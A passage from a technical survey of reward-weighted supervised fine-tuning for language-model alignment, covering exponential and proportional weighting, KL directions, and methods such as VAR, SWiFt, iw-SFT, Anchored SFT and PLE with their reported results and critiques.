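The four-response example makes small values of β look better than they are, because the effective sample size can never fall below 1 in 4. Suppose instead that the model generates a great many responses and their rewards follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of s. The effective share of the sample approaches exp(−s²/β²), and the KL divergence of π* from the reference model is s²/(2β²). With the example's standard deviation of 1.15:

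- At β = 1, about 27% of the responses effectively count, and π* is 0.66 nats from the reference model. Best-of-four keeps 25% of the responses and has a bound of 0.64 nats.
- At β = 0.5, only about 0.5% count, and the distance is 2.6 nats. Best-of-32 keeps 3% and has a bound of 2.5 nats.

On this measure, soft weighting at β = 0.5 wastes more of the sample than the filter it was meant to improve on. However, when the top two responses have nearly equal rewards, it gives them nearly equal weight, which best-of-n cannot do because it keeps only one.

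The effect of β depends on the scale of the rewards. Multiplying all rewards by ten has the same effect as dividing β by ten, so a value that works with one reward model can make the weights far too concentrated or too uniform with another.

### Two directions of KL divergence

The derivation switches the direction of the KL divergence halfway through, which matters because KL divergence is not symmetric. The RLHF objective minimises the reverse KL, KL(π ‖ π*), which averages over responses from the model being trained. Weighted SFT minimises the forward KL, KL(π* ‖ π), which averages over responses from the ideal policy. Both give the same result if the model can match π* exactly, but otherwise they lead to different approximations of π*.

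Suppose a prompt can have an answer in English or in French, and an answer has two halves. The ideal policy nearly always stays in one language. The model is too simple to remember how it began, so it chooses the language of each half independently. These are its best approximations under the two measures:

| Answer | Ideal policy | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| English throughout | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.953 |
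| French throughout | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.001 |
| English, then French | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.023 |
| French, then English | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.023 |

The forward KL heavily penalizes a model for giving almost no probability to a response the ideal policy often produces, so the model keeps both languages, and half of its answers mix them. The reverse KL penalizes a model for producing responses the ideal policy avoids, but only slightly for leaving out a good one. The model therefore settles on English, though French would do equally well, and rarely mixes the two.

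Weighted SFT should therefore preserve more variety than reinforcement learning, but it may also produce more bad responses. A real language model conditions on how a sentence began, so it could handle this particular prompt without compromise. But the same parameters have to work for every prompt, and training stops long before either optimum, so some compromise is unavoidable. The direction also matters less when β is small, because π* then has little variety to preserve.

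Another difference is that reinforcement learning keeps drawing new responses from the model, while weighted SFT on a fixed sample minimises the loss on that sample only. A model that fitted the sample perfectly would produce A with probability 0.53, B with 0.32, and nothing outside the four sampled responses. If there is only one response per prompt, a perfect fit makes that response certain, however small its weight. The weights then matter only because the model uses the same parameters for every prompt, so a heavily weighted response to one prompt affects the answers to others.

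### VAR

Du and colleagues call their method Variational Alignment with Re-weighting, or VAR. It works from an existing dataset and avoids generating anything during training. For a batch of B prompts with one response each, normally eight, it goes as follows:

1. Before training, the reward model scores every response in the batch against every prompt in the batch, which takes 64 scores for a batch of eight. The trainer stores them on disk.
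2. During training, the reference model gives the probability of each response for each prompt.
3. For each prompt xᵢ, the trainer estimates Z from the whole batch: Ẑ(xᵢ) = (1/B) Σⱼ exp(r(xᵢ,yⱼ)/β) · π_ref(yⱼ|xᵢ)
4. The response yᵢ gets the weight exp(r(xᵢ,yᵢ)/β)/Ẑ(xᵢ), and the model takes an SFT step.

The third step is meant to solve the problem of having only one response per prompt by also using the other seven responses, which people or models wrote for other prompts. The weights are always positive, which Du and colleagues consider important for stability.

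They trained four Llama and six Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, on 8,500 examples from OffsetBias, a preference dataset designed to counter reward-model biases. They chose OffsetBias after getting unreliable scores on the HH-RLHF training set. A reward model trained on OffsetBias supplied the rewards. The main baseline was DPO, and each method started from either the pretrained model or a version already trained with SFT. The table gives the average reward on 8,200 HH-RLHF test conversations covering helpfulness and harmlessness.

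| Model | Untrained | DPO | VAR | SFT, then DPO | SFT, then VAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.2-1B | 25.88 | 45.66 | 57.44 | 62.98 | 65.84 |
| Llama3.2-3B | 30.33 | 58.42 | 61.51 | 69.00 | 68.52 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 37.68 | 59.48 | 62.06 | 68.04 | 68.32 |
| Llama2-13B | 29.59 | 51.61 | 60.56 | 59.24 | 64.09 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 29.06 | 55.93 | 59.00 | 58.68 | 61.77 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 30.36 | 56.41 | 65.73 | 59.86 | 66.69 |
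| Qwen2.5-3B | 39.96 | 63.17 | 67.24 | 57.98 | 68.75 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 44.17 | 65.35 | 67.98 | 61.77 | 67.65 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 36.55 | 57.03 | 66.94 | 67.97 | 69.22 |
| Qwen2.5-32B (4-bit) | 37.27 | 34.02 | 48.73 | 30.61 | 52.45 |

VAR scored higher than DPO in 19 of the 20 comparisons. Its average lead was 7.0 points when training started from the pretrained models and 5.7 when it started from the SFT models. The 32-billion-parameter model, which the team trained at reduced numerical precision, accounts for a good part of both averages. On that model, DPO did worse than no training, which suggests something was wrong with the DPO run.

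The gap between VAR and DPO is clearest when the model has not gone through SFT first, as one would expect, because VAR, unlike DPO, is itself a form of SFT. With SFT first, the difference on the 3-billion- and 8-billion-parameter Llama models is less than half a point in either direction.

VAR also mostly did better than DPO when GPT-4o compared their answers with the dataset's preferred ones. On Llama models already trained with RLHF, VAR's win rates were 61.5% at 1 billion parameters, 73.6% at 3 billion and 71.1% at 8 billion, compared with 29.2%, 66.4% and 49.4% for DPO. Among the other models, the two methods were about level on Llama2-13B, and DPO was slightly ahead on Qwen2.5-14B. DPO's reward on validation data tended to fall from early in training, while VAR's rose and then levelled off.

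### The two headline figures

The abstract of the journal version (2026) reports an average gain of 7.16% over DPO and attributes it to helpfulness and harmlessness. That number exactly matches the average gain in a different experiment, on general benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics, programming and reasoning:

| Model | Method | MMLU (knowledge) | GSM8K (mathematics) | HumanEval (programming) | BBH (reasoning) | Average |
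|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | Untrained | 37.46 | 1.90 | 3.05 | 12.77 | 13.79 |
| Llama2-7B | DPO | 32.45 | 4.55 | 7.32 | 39.10 | 20.86 |
| Llama2-7B | A-LoL | 35.78 | 4.09 | 12.80 | 38.16 | 22.71 |
| Llama2-7B | VAR | 38.57 | 6.67 | 14.02 | 37.56 | 24.20 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Untrained | 67.13 | 86.13 | 64.63 | 29.30 | 61.80 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | DPO | 68.64 | 74.53 | 33.54 | 53.06 | 57.44 |
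| Qwen2.5-7B | A-LoL | 68.62 | 64.97 | 54.88 | 61.14 | 62.40 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | VAR | 69.11 | 74.30 | 68.90 | 61.35 | 68.42 |

A-LoL (Advantage-Leftover-Lunch) is an earlier method that weights a fixed dataset by advantage. VAR leads DPO by 3.34 points on Llama and 10.98 on Qwen, a mean of 7.16. About four-fifths of the Qwen lead comes from HumanEval, where DPO halved the untrained model's score. VAR mostly avoided that drop, though its own GSM8K score fell by 12 points.

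The training data came from UltraFeedback, in which several language models answer each prompt and GPT-4 grades the answers. Du and colleagues sampled 10,000 prompts with four answers each and trained VAR on only the highest-graded answer. They therefore discarded three of every four responses before computing any weights, although VAR's main appeal is that it can learn from every response. The results on two conversation tests were mixed. DPO had a higher length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 (8.73% to VAR's 8.26%), and VAR scored higher on Arena-Hard (10.8% to DPO's 8.6%).

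The other headline figure is a speed-up of more than five times over GRPO. It rests on two models with 3 billion parameters:

| Model | Method | Average reward | Time per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | GRPO | 68.23 | 2 h 54 min |
| Qwen2.5-3B | VAR | 67.25 | 42 min |
| Llama3.2-3B | SFT, then GRPO | 60.34 | 3 h 8 min |
| Llama3.2-3B | VAR | 61.51 | 37 min |

The ratios are 4.1 and 5.1. GRPO's time includes generating new responses, whereas VAR uses existing responses, and its time excludes scoring them. At eight scores per example, scoring OffsetBias takes about 68,000 calls to the reward model. The times are also per epoch, or one pass through the training data, so they do not show how long each method took to reach a given quality, although the abstract describes the gain as faster convergence.

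The comparison on Llama probably understates what GRPO can do, since GRPO after SFT reached 60.34 while DPO after SFT reached 69.00 on the same model. On Qwen, GRPO scored a point higher than VAR. These results suggest that training on a fixed, well-chosen dataset takes much less compute than GRPO and can get about as high a score from the reward model.

### Does the reward survive in VAR's weights?

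VAR's estimate of Z, as written, has a serious problem because it multiplies each exponential by π_ref(yⱼ|xᵢ), the probability that the reference model would give response yⱼ to prompt xᵢ. That probability is tiny when yⱼ was written for a different prompt.

If the reference model gives the tokens of a 100-token response an average (geometric mean) probability of 0.4 after the right prompt and 0.2 after the wrong one, the response is 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) times as likely after the right prompt. Rewards can't make up the difference. At β = 1, the gap between A's reward and D's contributes a factor of only 20. A smaller β would magnify reward gaps, but the response written for the prompt will usually also have the higher reward, so its lead would grow.

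The prompt's own response therefore supplies practically the whole sum:

Ẑ(xᵢ) ≈ (1/B) · exp(r(xᵢ,yᵢ)/β) · π_ref(yᵢ|xᵢ)

Dividing exp(r(xᵢ,yᵢ)/β) by this gives a weight of

B / π_ref(yᵢ|xᵢ)

The reward cancels, leaving a weight that depends only on how improbable the response was. With the numbers above, the weight is about 5 × 10⁴⁰. No ordinary training run could use such a weight directly, so the experiments presumably relied on some other calculation.

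An earlier version of the paper, *Simplify RLHF as Reward-Weighted SFT* (2025), uses a different formula that multiplies the numerator by π_ref(yᵢ|xᵢ) too and leaves out the factor of 1/B. This keeps every weight between 0 and 1, but the reward still cancels and almost every weight is extremely close to 1, which makes the method plain SFT. The formula also counts the reference model twice when the responses come from it, once in the sampling and once in the weight. An appendix offers a proof that the loss leads to π*, but it sums over all possible responses equally instead of averaging over sampled ones.

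The formula changed between the two versions, but the results tables they share are the same. Neither version explains, in its main text or appendices, how the reward avoids cancelling. Both justify the estimate on the grounds that the responses in a large enough batch are spread evenly over all possible responses, but eight fluent answers to eight different questions are far from an even sample of all possible text.

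The trainer could fix the method simply by using the average probability per token in place of the probability of the whole response, which would shrink the factor of 10³⁰ to 2. With seven other responses that each score −1.0 for the prompt, the earlier formula would then give a weight of 0.85 to a response with a reward of 2.0 and 0.22 to one with a reward of −1.0. Implementations of related losses often average over tokens in this way, and VAR's may do so. The printed formulas can't settle this, so it would have to be checked in the released code.

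Several of the reported results fit the suspicion that the weights did little:

- Batches of 2, 4 and 8 gave average benchmark scores of 67.49, 68.28 and 68.42. Du and colleagues take this as a sign of robustness, but scores would also barely move if the rest of the batch had no influence on the weights.
- They estimated Z from responses that the reference model had generated for the same prompt, which is far closer to what the theory requires. The score was 68.32, almost the same as with the borrowed responses.
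- The variance of Ẑ fell sharply as the batch grew from 2 to 8. If only one term matters, Ẑ is that term divided by B, and its variance must fall 16-fold over that range. A low variance is no evidence that the estimate is accurate.
- After SFT and VAR, Llama3.1-8B wrote answers of about the same length as after SFT alone, while DPO doubled the length. In the one worked example, a question about the capacity of a car's fuel tank, the reward was 31.36 after SFT, 31.69 after SFT and VAR, and 60.75 for a rambling answer after SFT and DPO.

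None of these observations is conclusive. Comparing VAR with SFT alone, on the same data and for the same number of steps, would have tested the point directly, but the tables do not include this comparison. VAR's lead over DPO therefore can't be credited to exponential weighting, because plain SFT on good responses might have done as well. The paper also does not state the value of β, so a reader can't work out how uneven the intended weights were.

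### Other ways to handle Z

The flaw affects only VAR's estimate, and the derivation still holds. The most direct fix is to sample several responses to each prompt and divide by the sum of the exponentials of their rewards, as in the four-response example. This brings back the need to generate responses, though the trainer can generate them all in advance.

Another approach changes the reward so that Z is known exactly. It replaces each reward with u, the fraction of the reference model's responses to that prompt that the response beats. If ties are rare, u is spread evenly between 0 and 1 whatever the original scores, so Z equals β(e^(1/β) − 1) for every prompt. At β = 1, the best response gets a weight of 1.58, a median one 0.96 and the worst 0.58. At β = 0.1, the best gets 10 and a median one 0.07. Estimating u still requires a sample of responses, and u discards the size of the original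 reward gaps.

Li, Leng and colleagues, in *Reward Alignment Optimization*, use a reward model to set a target probability for each response and fit the policy to those targets offline. They handle normalization with a relation between the normalizing terms, which they call "prefix consistency". *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* keeps the weighted SFT loss but changes the objective behind it. It replaces RLHF's KL penalty and clipping with a single form of regularization that balances their aims, and reports better results than both RLHF and online preference learning.

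## Weights proportional to reward, and the link to policy gradients

Using the reward itself as the weight is simpler than exponential weighting because there is no temperature to choose. The loss on a response is −r(x,y) · log π(y|x), so a response with a reward of 3 gets twice the weight of one with a reward of 1.5. Proportional weights are derived from a lower bound on the average reward alone, whereas exponential weights are derived from the full RLHF objective, including its KL penalty.

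### The lower bound

Let π₀ be the model that generated the responses and π the model in training. Write E_π for an average over responses sampled from π. The trainer wants to maximise E_π[r] but has samples only from π₀, so the average needs importance sampling again:

E_π[r] = E_π₀[u · r], where u = π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)

This is exact but hard to use, because u is a product over all the tokens of a response and can become enormous. A standard inequality removes it. For any positive u,

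u ≥ 1 + log u

with equality only at u = 1. At u = 2 the right-hand side is 1.69, and at u = 10 it is 3.30. Multiplying both sides by a reward that is zero or positive preserves the inequality, so

E_π[r] ≥ E_π₀[r · (1 + log u)] = E_π₀[r · log π(y|x)] + C

C contains every term that does not depend on π. The rest is SFT on π₀'s responses, with each response's log-probability multiplied by its reward.

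Mukherjee, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *Offline RL by Reward-Weighted Fine-Tuning for Conversation Optimization*, turn this bound into a training method. The derivation and results described here are from an earlier version of the paper, *Learning to Clarify by Reinforcement Learning Through Reward-Weighted Fine-Tuning*. The bound has two conditions. No reward may be negative, because a negative reward reverses the inequality for that response. And the bound is tight only when π equals π₀, so it becomes less informative as training moves the model. It still gives a useful guarantee. Since the bound equals the true average reward at the start, any change that raises the bound must raise the average reward by at least as much. (This applies to the full average over π₀'s responses, and a small sample can mislead.)

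Suppose A to D are the only possible responses and π₀ gives each a probability of ¼. D's reward of −1.0 breaks the first condition, so the trainer adds 1 to all four rewards, making them 3.0, 2.5, 1.5 and 0, with an average of 1.75. The weighted loss is smallest when each response's probability is proportional to π₀ times its reward, which gives 0.43, 0.36, 0.21 and 0. The average reward rises to 2.50, while the bound at that point is 2.32. The best possible policy would always give A and average 3.0.

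### The same gradient as reinforcement learning

Two gradients show how close this is to the method it replaces:

Weighted fine-tuning: E_π₀[r · ∇log π(y|x)]

Policy gradient: E_π[r · ∇log π(y|x)]

The two gradients differ only in which model supplies the responses. Before the first update, π equals π₀, so the gradients are identical and the first step of weighted fine-tuning is a step of REINFORCE, the simplest policy-gradient algorithm. After that, they diverge. In the example, weighted fine-tuning on the old responses stops when A reaches 43%, but the policy gradient would still raise A's probability because A's reward is above the new average.

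Resampling restores the match with policy gradients. If the trainer fits the weights perfectly, samples from the new model and repeats, the probabilities after k rounds are proportional to rᵏ. A's share is 51% after two rounds and 86% after ten. A trainer who resamples after every gradient step is running REINFORCE. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) describes the same trade-off in training without negative examples, which keeps the objective from increasing without limit but also holds the model near the one that produced the data and limits progress before the next sampling.

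Weighting responses by reward therefore avoids the machinery of reinforcement learning. It uses no value model, probability ratio or clipping, and Mukherjee and colleagues implemented their method by modifying the SFT code in a standard library. The objective is still average reward, though, and they call the method offline reinforcement learning, meaning reinforcement learning from a dataset collected in advance. In practice, it differs from policy gradients in how long the trainer keeps using the same responses. Generating new responses every few steps makes it a basic policy-gradient algorithm, whose main weakness is noisy gradients.

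### Sensitivity to the zero point

Because the reward model's zero point is arbitrary, the trainer could equally have added 11 instead of 1. The resulting weights are very different:

| Response | Original reward | Share after adding 1 | Share after adding 11 | Exponential share, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 0.43 | 0.28 | 0.53 |
| B | 1.5 | 0.36 | 0.27 | 0.32 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.12 |
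| D | −1.0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.03 |
| Average reward after a perfect fit | | 1.50 | 0.86 | 1.58 |

Adding 11 to every reward instead of 1 removes most of the benefit. A perfect fit to the weighted data raises the average reward by exactly the variance of the weights divided by their mean. The average reward before training was 0.75 on the original scale, so the mean weight is 1.75 with a constant of 1 and 11.75 with a constant of 11. The variance is 1.31 in both cases, so the gain falls from 0.75 to 0.11. Adding a constant to the rewards does not change normalised exponential weights.

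Adding a constant c to every reward adds c · E_π₀[log π(y|x)] to the objective, which is the SFT objective on π₀'s own responses. Up to a term that does not depend on π, this equals −c · KL(π₀ ‖ π). The reward's zero point therefore sets the strength of an implicit KL penalty towards the model that generated the data, and a trainer who uses raw reward-model scores sets that strength by accident.

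The problem is worse with many prompts, because the zero point can also vary between them. If one prompt's rewards were all ten points higher, its total weight would be 47 instead of 7, giving it nearly seven times as much influence for no reason related to quality. A verifier avoids this because its scores have a natural zero: if wrong answers score 0 and right ones score 1, proportional weighting is the same as keeping every correct response.

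### Subtracting a baseline

If adding a constant weakens the signal, subtracting one should strengthen it. Reinforcement-learning algorithms routinely subtract a baseline b, usually an estimate of the average reward. On fresh samples, this leaves the gradient unbiased and can greatly reduce its noise. Mukherjee and colleagues give the example of rewards between 9 and 10, which scale the gradient by about 10. Subtracting 9 would put these rewards between 0 and 1, seemingly without changing the problem.

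Subtracting the average of 0.75 from the example rewards gives weights of 1.25, 0.75, −0.25 and −1.75. Subtracting the average always makes some weights negative unless all the responses have the same reward. Training then directly lowers the probability of C and D, and the lower bound no longer holds. Once the model has moved away from π₀, the baseline also changes the expected gradient, because subtracting b reduces the coefficient of the hidden KL penalty by b, as the calculation above shows.

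In *Asymmetric REINFORCE for off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, Arnal, Narozniak and colleagues (2025) study how the baseline moves a method between SFT and reinforcement learning on old samples. A lower baseline emphasises high-reward responses, and a higher one penalises low-reward responses more. They prove that the policy improves as long as the baseline does not exceed the expected reward, and they find that training on old samples works better when it relies more on good responses than on bad ones. For the example prompt, a baseline of 0 would satisfy their condition and a baseline of 1 would not. Their guarantee can therefore hold with a few negative weights, which the simple bound does not allow.

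Mukherjee and colleagues tested both options. Their first method, ReFit, uses non-negative rewards as weights. The second, SWiFt, takes each reward, subtracts the average reward for several responses to the same prompt, and divides by the standard deviation of those rewards. For A to D this gives 0.94, 0.57, −0.19 and −1.32, the same as GRPO's advantages except for a slightly different standard deviation formula. Unlike GRPO, SWiFt computes these weights once for a fixed dataset and does not clip. SWiFt's objective is not guaranteed to be a lower bound on the true objective, but the gap between them is bounded by an amount that grows with the largest ratio between π and π₀.

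### Training on whole conversations

The method extends easily to conversations with several turns. The probability of a conversation is the product of the probabilities of the model's turns and the user's replies. The probabilities of the user's replies do not depend on the model's parameters, so they drop out of the gradient. Each of the model's turns is weighted by the reward of the whole conversation.

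The experiments used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 500 tasks from each of six datasets: four of exam and science questions (ARC, MMLU, OpenBookQA and SciQA), one of database queries (CoSQL) and one of mathematics tutoring (MathDial). A simulated user asked for a solution, then encouraged the model to think more deeply, then asked for a final answer. The model attempted each task three times at different temperatures. GPT-4o gave each conversation an overall score out of ten, which was divided by ten to give the reward.

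All the trained methods learned from the same conversations. STaR-GATE does SFT on the highest-scoring ones only, and a variant adds distillation. StepDPO applies DPO to preferred and rejected replies at each step. (Ordinary DPO without a conversation did about as well as StepDPO.) The table gives the percentage of correct final answers when the prompt asked the model to write out its reasoning:

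| Dataset | Untrained | STaR-GATE | STaR-GATE, distilled | StepDPO | ReFit | SWiFt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | 37.7 | 69.9 | 75.8 | 64.0 | 78.9 | 79.9 |
| MMLU | 27.7 | 60.0 | 55.5 | 63.9 | 71.0 | 70.3 |
| OpenBookQA | 36.3 | 65.5 | 69.0 | 61.1 | 65.0 | 68.1 |
| SciQA | 49.6 | 81.9 | 90.3 | 81.9 | 91.6 | 92.5 |
| CoSQL | 20.0 | 61.7 | 49.2 | 52.5 | 65.0 | 65.0 |
| MathDial | 0.0 | 4.7 | 11.7 | 14.7 | 8.7 | 19.3 |

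SWiFt averaged 65.9% across the six, ReFit 63.4% and STaR-GATE 57.3%. Mukherjee and colleagues attribute the gains to using the full reward, whereas filtering and DPO reduce it to a yes-or-no label. The evidence for this is weaker when the prompt did not ask for written reasoning. Without that request, STaR-GATE scored 79.7% on ARC, ahead of SWiFt at 77.8% and ReFit at 77.3%. On MMLU and OpenBookQA, ReFit led STaR-GATE by less than one point, with standard errors of three to four points. SWiFt had the highest accuracy in seven of the 12 experiments.

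Training lowered the rewards it was supposed to raise, even though accuracy more than doubled. On MMLU with written reasoning, GPT-4o gave the untrained model an average overall mark of 5.87 and both trained versions 5.59. On CoSQL, the mark fell from 5.65 to about 4.9. GPT-4o also marked the untrained model's MMLU conversations slightly higher for choosing the right answer. Much of the gain in accuracy may therefore have come from stating the final answer in a form that the automatic check could match.

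The comparison includes neither PPO nor GRPO. One reason the paper gives is that both methods need token-level reward models, but GRPO in its usual form takes only one score per response.

### Importance-weighted SFT

The bound loosens as the model moves away from π₀, and resampling is one remedy. Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, propose another that keeps the original data. They introduce a third distribution, q, and apply the inequality to π/q instead of π/π₀:

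E_π[r] ≥ E_π₀[(q(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) · r · log π(y|x)] + a term that does not depend on π

The bound reduces to the earlier one when q equals π₀. If q equals π instead, the bound is tight and its gradient is exactly the policy gradient, estimated from old samples. In practice, q is a slightly out-of-date copy of the model that the trainer refreshes during the run. On a filtered dataset, every kept response has a reward of 1, so its weight is q/π₀, which measures how much more likely the response is under q than under π₀. Training with these weights is called importance-weighted SFT (iw-SFT).

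Qin and Springenberg give the example of a machine with two levers. The left one pays out half the time and the right one always. If a policy chooses at random, the filtered dataset has twice as many right pulls as left, and SFT on that dataset trains the policy to pull right two-thirds of the time. The average reward rises from 0.75 to 0.83 and then stops improving. With importance weights, the odds of pulling right double each time q is updated to match a fully trained model, going from 2:1 to 4:1 to 8:1. Resampling and filtering again would have the same effect but would require new pulls.

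The drawback is that this brings back the ratio that the inequality had removed. If training makes each token of a 1,000-token response 1% more likely, the weight is about 21,000. Qin and Springenberg therefore restrict each token's contribution to a range from 0.2 to 1.8 and shrink it by a factor of ten. Their printed formula applies that range to the logarithm of the ratio, but they cannot have run it that way, because every token would then add at least 0.02 to the exponent, and a 1,000-token response would start with a weight of almost 500 million before any training. The range makes sense for the ratio itself, where 1 means no change.

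In the main experiment they trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 carefully selected solutions to difficult problems, and compared it with published results for plain SFT on the same data:

| Method | AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond (science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26.7 | 84.0 | 49.0 |
| SFT | 56.7 | 94.4 | 60.6 |
| iw-SFT, weights per token | 63.3 | 95.2 | 60.6 |
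| iw-SFT, weights per response | 66.7 | 94.8 | 64.1 |

AIME 2024 has 30 questions, so the ten-point gain is three more correct answers. The bound also does not strictly apply, because another model had written the solutions and Qin and Springenberg, who did not have its probabilities, used the starting model in place of π₀. The weights therefore measure how much training has already raised a solution's probability.

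They also tested a coarser form of proportional weighting on simulated robots. It combines the top 10%, 5% and 2% of recorded attempts, so the top 2% appear three times in the data. On a kitchen task, this raised the score from 45.6 with plain SFT to 58.2. Adding importance weights raised it to 61.8, a smaller gain that was within the spread between runs.

A later test of iw-SFT was less favourable. In *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Zhu, Su and colleagues (2025) trained LLaMA-2-7B on 10,000 medical questions. Average accuracy was 33.0% with iw-SFT and 33.4% with plain SFT. On programming, the averages were 25.7% with iw-SFT and 26.4% with SFT. The medical run took 8.3 hours with iw-SFT and about half an hour with SFT.

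### Two corrections

Weights that rise with a response's probability create a feedback loop. A response that becomes more likely gets more weight, which makes it more likely still, and the model ends up learning from a shrinking part of the data. Zhu and colleagues analyse this in Dynamic Fine-Tuning (DFT), the method from *On the Generalization of SFT* (2025), which multiplies the loss on each token by the probability the model currently gives it. They show that DFT is another choice of q, one that gives a tighter bound than SFT but does nothing to keep the model near its starting point.

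Their correction, Anchored SFT, adds a KL penalty towards the original model. In the medical test, the untrained model averaged 31.4%, DFT 29.2% (26.0% in a second table) and Anchored SFT 42.0%. SFT with the same kind of penalty reached only 31.0%, so the gain depended on combining the penalty with DFT. In mathematics, where the base model started with more knowledge of the material, DFT did not collapse and the anchor added little at 10,000 examples (28.8% against 27.8%). The penalty requires a reference model, which raised memory use from 39 to 88 gigabytes, though a LoRA version needed 41 and scored 39.5%. The benefit has not carried over reliably to other models. In *GFT*, Gan, Pan and colleagues (2026) compared methods on six mathematics benchmarks. Anchored SFT scored higher than plain SFT on all six with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but lower on all six with DeepSeekMath-7B.

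Wen, He and colleagues (2026), in *Online Self-Weighted Fine-Tuning*, reverse the weighting, so that an example counts for less as the model gets better at it. The training data are questions with expert solutions. The current model attempts each question twice, a verifier checks the attempts, and the expert solution is weighted by 1 minus the success rate, so its weight is 1, 0.5 or 0. This weight is the advantage of a correct answer when the baseline is the model's own success rate, and it is never negative. The model trains only on the expert solutions, so it can learn from questions it always gets wrong, where GRPO has no signal. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that their derivation is a heuristic, because it treats a correct answer as certain in one place and keeps the model's real success rate in another. With the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, accuracy rose from 76.4% with SFT to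 79.0% on MATH-500 and from 27.3% to 32.3% on GPQA Diamond. With the 0.6-billion-parameter model, accuracy on MATH-500 stayed at 24.2%, while GRPO with eight attempts per question reached 36.2%. In a separate test with four attempts per question, the smaller model scored 20.7% on GPQA Diamond with the success-rate weights and 15.2% with random weights of the same average, so the gain did not come only from taking smaller steps. The method needs a reliable yes-or-no verifier, and Wen and colleagues have not tested it on open-ended responses or graded rewards.

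## Label enhancement and the PLE algorithm

Progressively Label Enhancement (PLE) is a weighting method that compares two responses to each prompt. The model writes one as usual and the other guided by written principles. Liu, Xu and Geng designed PLE to learn from both responses, whereas a filter would keep only the better one. The name comes from label enhancement, a way of turning yes-or-no labels into degrees. Researchers first developed label enhancement for classification problems such as tagging photographs.

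### From yes-or-no labels to degrees

A photograph of a beach might carry the single label "sky", two labels, "sky" and "sea", or a set of proportions, such as sky 0.5, sea 0.3 and sand 0.2. In *Label Distribution Learning*, Geng (2014) proposed training classifiers on such proportions. Each proportion measures how well a label describes the photograph, and the full set is called a label distribution. An ordinary single label is the special case in which one proportion is 1 and the rest are 0.

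Proportions are expensive to collect, so most datasets record only which labels apply. Label enhancement estimates the missing proportions from these yes-or-no labels. *Label Enhancement for Label Distribution Learning* (2018) also uses the similarities between examples and the correlations between labels. In one of its illustrations, a picture of a car gets a "no" for both "tank" and "airplane", which hides the fact that "airplane" is further from the truth. *Variational Label Enhancement* (Xu, Shu and colleagues, 2020) treats the proportions as hidden variables and infers them statistically.

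The experiments in *Multi-Label Learning with Label Enhancement* (2017) required the opposite conversion, from known proportions to yes-or-no labels. The procedure accepts labels from the largest proportion downwards until their total reaches a threshold, then marks accepted labels +1 and the others −1. With a threshold of 0.7, the beach photograph would get +1 for sky and sea and −1 for sand. This removes the difference between sky and sea, and gives sea and sand opposite labels although their proportions, 0.3 and 0.2, are close.

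A filter discards differences between rewards in much the same way. In the four-response example, best-of-four rejects both B, which scores half a point below A, and D, which scores three points below A.

In PLE, the prompt takes the place of the photograph and the responses take the place of the labels. The analogy is loose because the reward model supplies graded scores from the start, so PLE doesn't have to recover them. It only keeps the scores that a filter would discard. Exponential weighting also keeps them, so it would count as label enhancement in this sense too.

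### One training step

Liu, Xu and Geng (2024), in *Progressively Selective Label Enhancement for Language Model Alignment*, give two reasons for using every generated response. Generating text is slow, so discarding most of it is wasteful, and fields such as medicine and chip design lack the large, high-quality datasets that other methods rely on. They say they are the first to identify this waste of generated data, although reward-weighted regression was already training robots on every attempted action in 2007.

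PLE begins with a model that has been through SFT. Each step then goes as follows:

1. The model answers each prompt in a batch in the normal way. This is the plain response.
2. The model answers the same prompt again with a set of principles placed in front of it. They call for steering users away from illegal, immoral or harmful topics, giving accurate and current information, and being positive and engaging. This is the guided response.
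3. The reward model scores both as answers to the original prompt. Write Δ for the guided score minus the plain score.
4. If Δ is greater than a threshold τ, the trainer applies a ranking loss, which raises the probability of the guided response and lowers that of the plain one: L_rank = π(y_plain|x) − π(y_guided|x)
5. Otherwise the trainer treats the two as similar in quality and applies a weighted loss to both: L_weighted = −[w_plain · π(y_plain|x) + w_guided · π(y_guided|x)]
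6. The trainer lowers the threshold, on a schedule that comes with a convergence theorem, and moves on to the next batch.

Liu and colleagues illustrate the two cases with a question about embezzlement and one about what to wear to a job interview. The model helps the would-be embezzler without the principles but declines with them, so the guided response should score much higher and trigger the ranking loss. Both answers about interview clothes are reasonable, so that pair should use the weighted loss.

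Both losses use the guided response's probability given the prompt alone, so training teaches the model to give that response without seeing the principles. This is a form of context distillation, which trains a model to behave as though certain instructions were always present. It also lets PLE go slightly beyond filtering, because the principles can bring out a response that the model would almost never give to the prompt alone.

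According to the August 2024 version of the algorithm, PLE adds each new batch of generated responses to a growing training set, then trains on the whole set again. After 100 steps, it would have trained 100 times on the first batch, which came from the weakest version of the model, and once on the last. Most of its training would therefore be on old responses, yet its loss has neither PPO's clipping nor a KL penalty.

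### Two formulas for the weights

The formulas and results described here come from two preprint versions of the paper, dated August and October 2024. They differ on the weights in the fifth step. The August version uses normalised exponential weights with a temperature of 1:

w_guided = exp(s_guided) / (exp(s_guided) + exp(s_plain)) = σ(Δ)

w_plain = 1 − σ(Δ)

The guided response's weight is the Bradley–Terry probability that a labeler would prefer it to the plain response. If the guided response scores 0.1 higher, its weight is 0.525 and the plain response's is 0.475. PLE has no temperature to adjust if the reward model's scores are on an unsuitable scale. The weights are nonnegative and sum to 1, so they form a label distribution as *Generalized Label Enhancement with Sample Correlations* (2020) defines it.

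The October version rescales the weights to run from −1 to 1, by doubling each one and subtracting 1:

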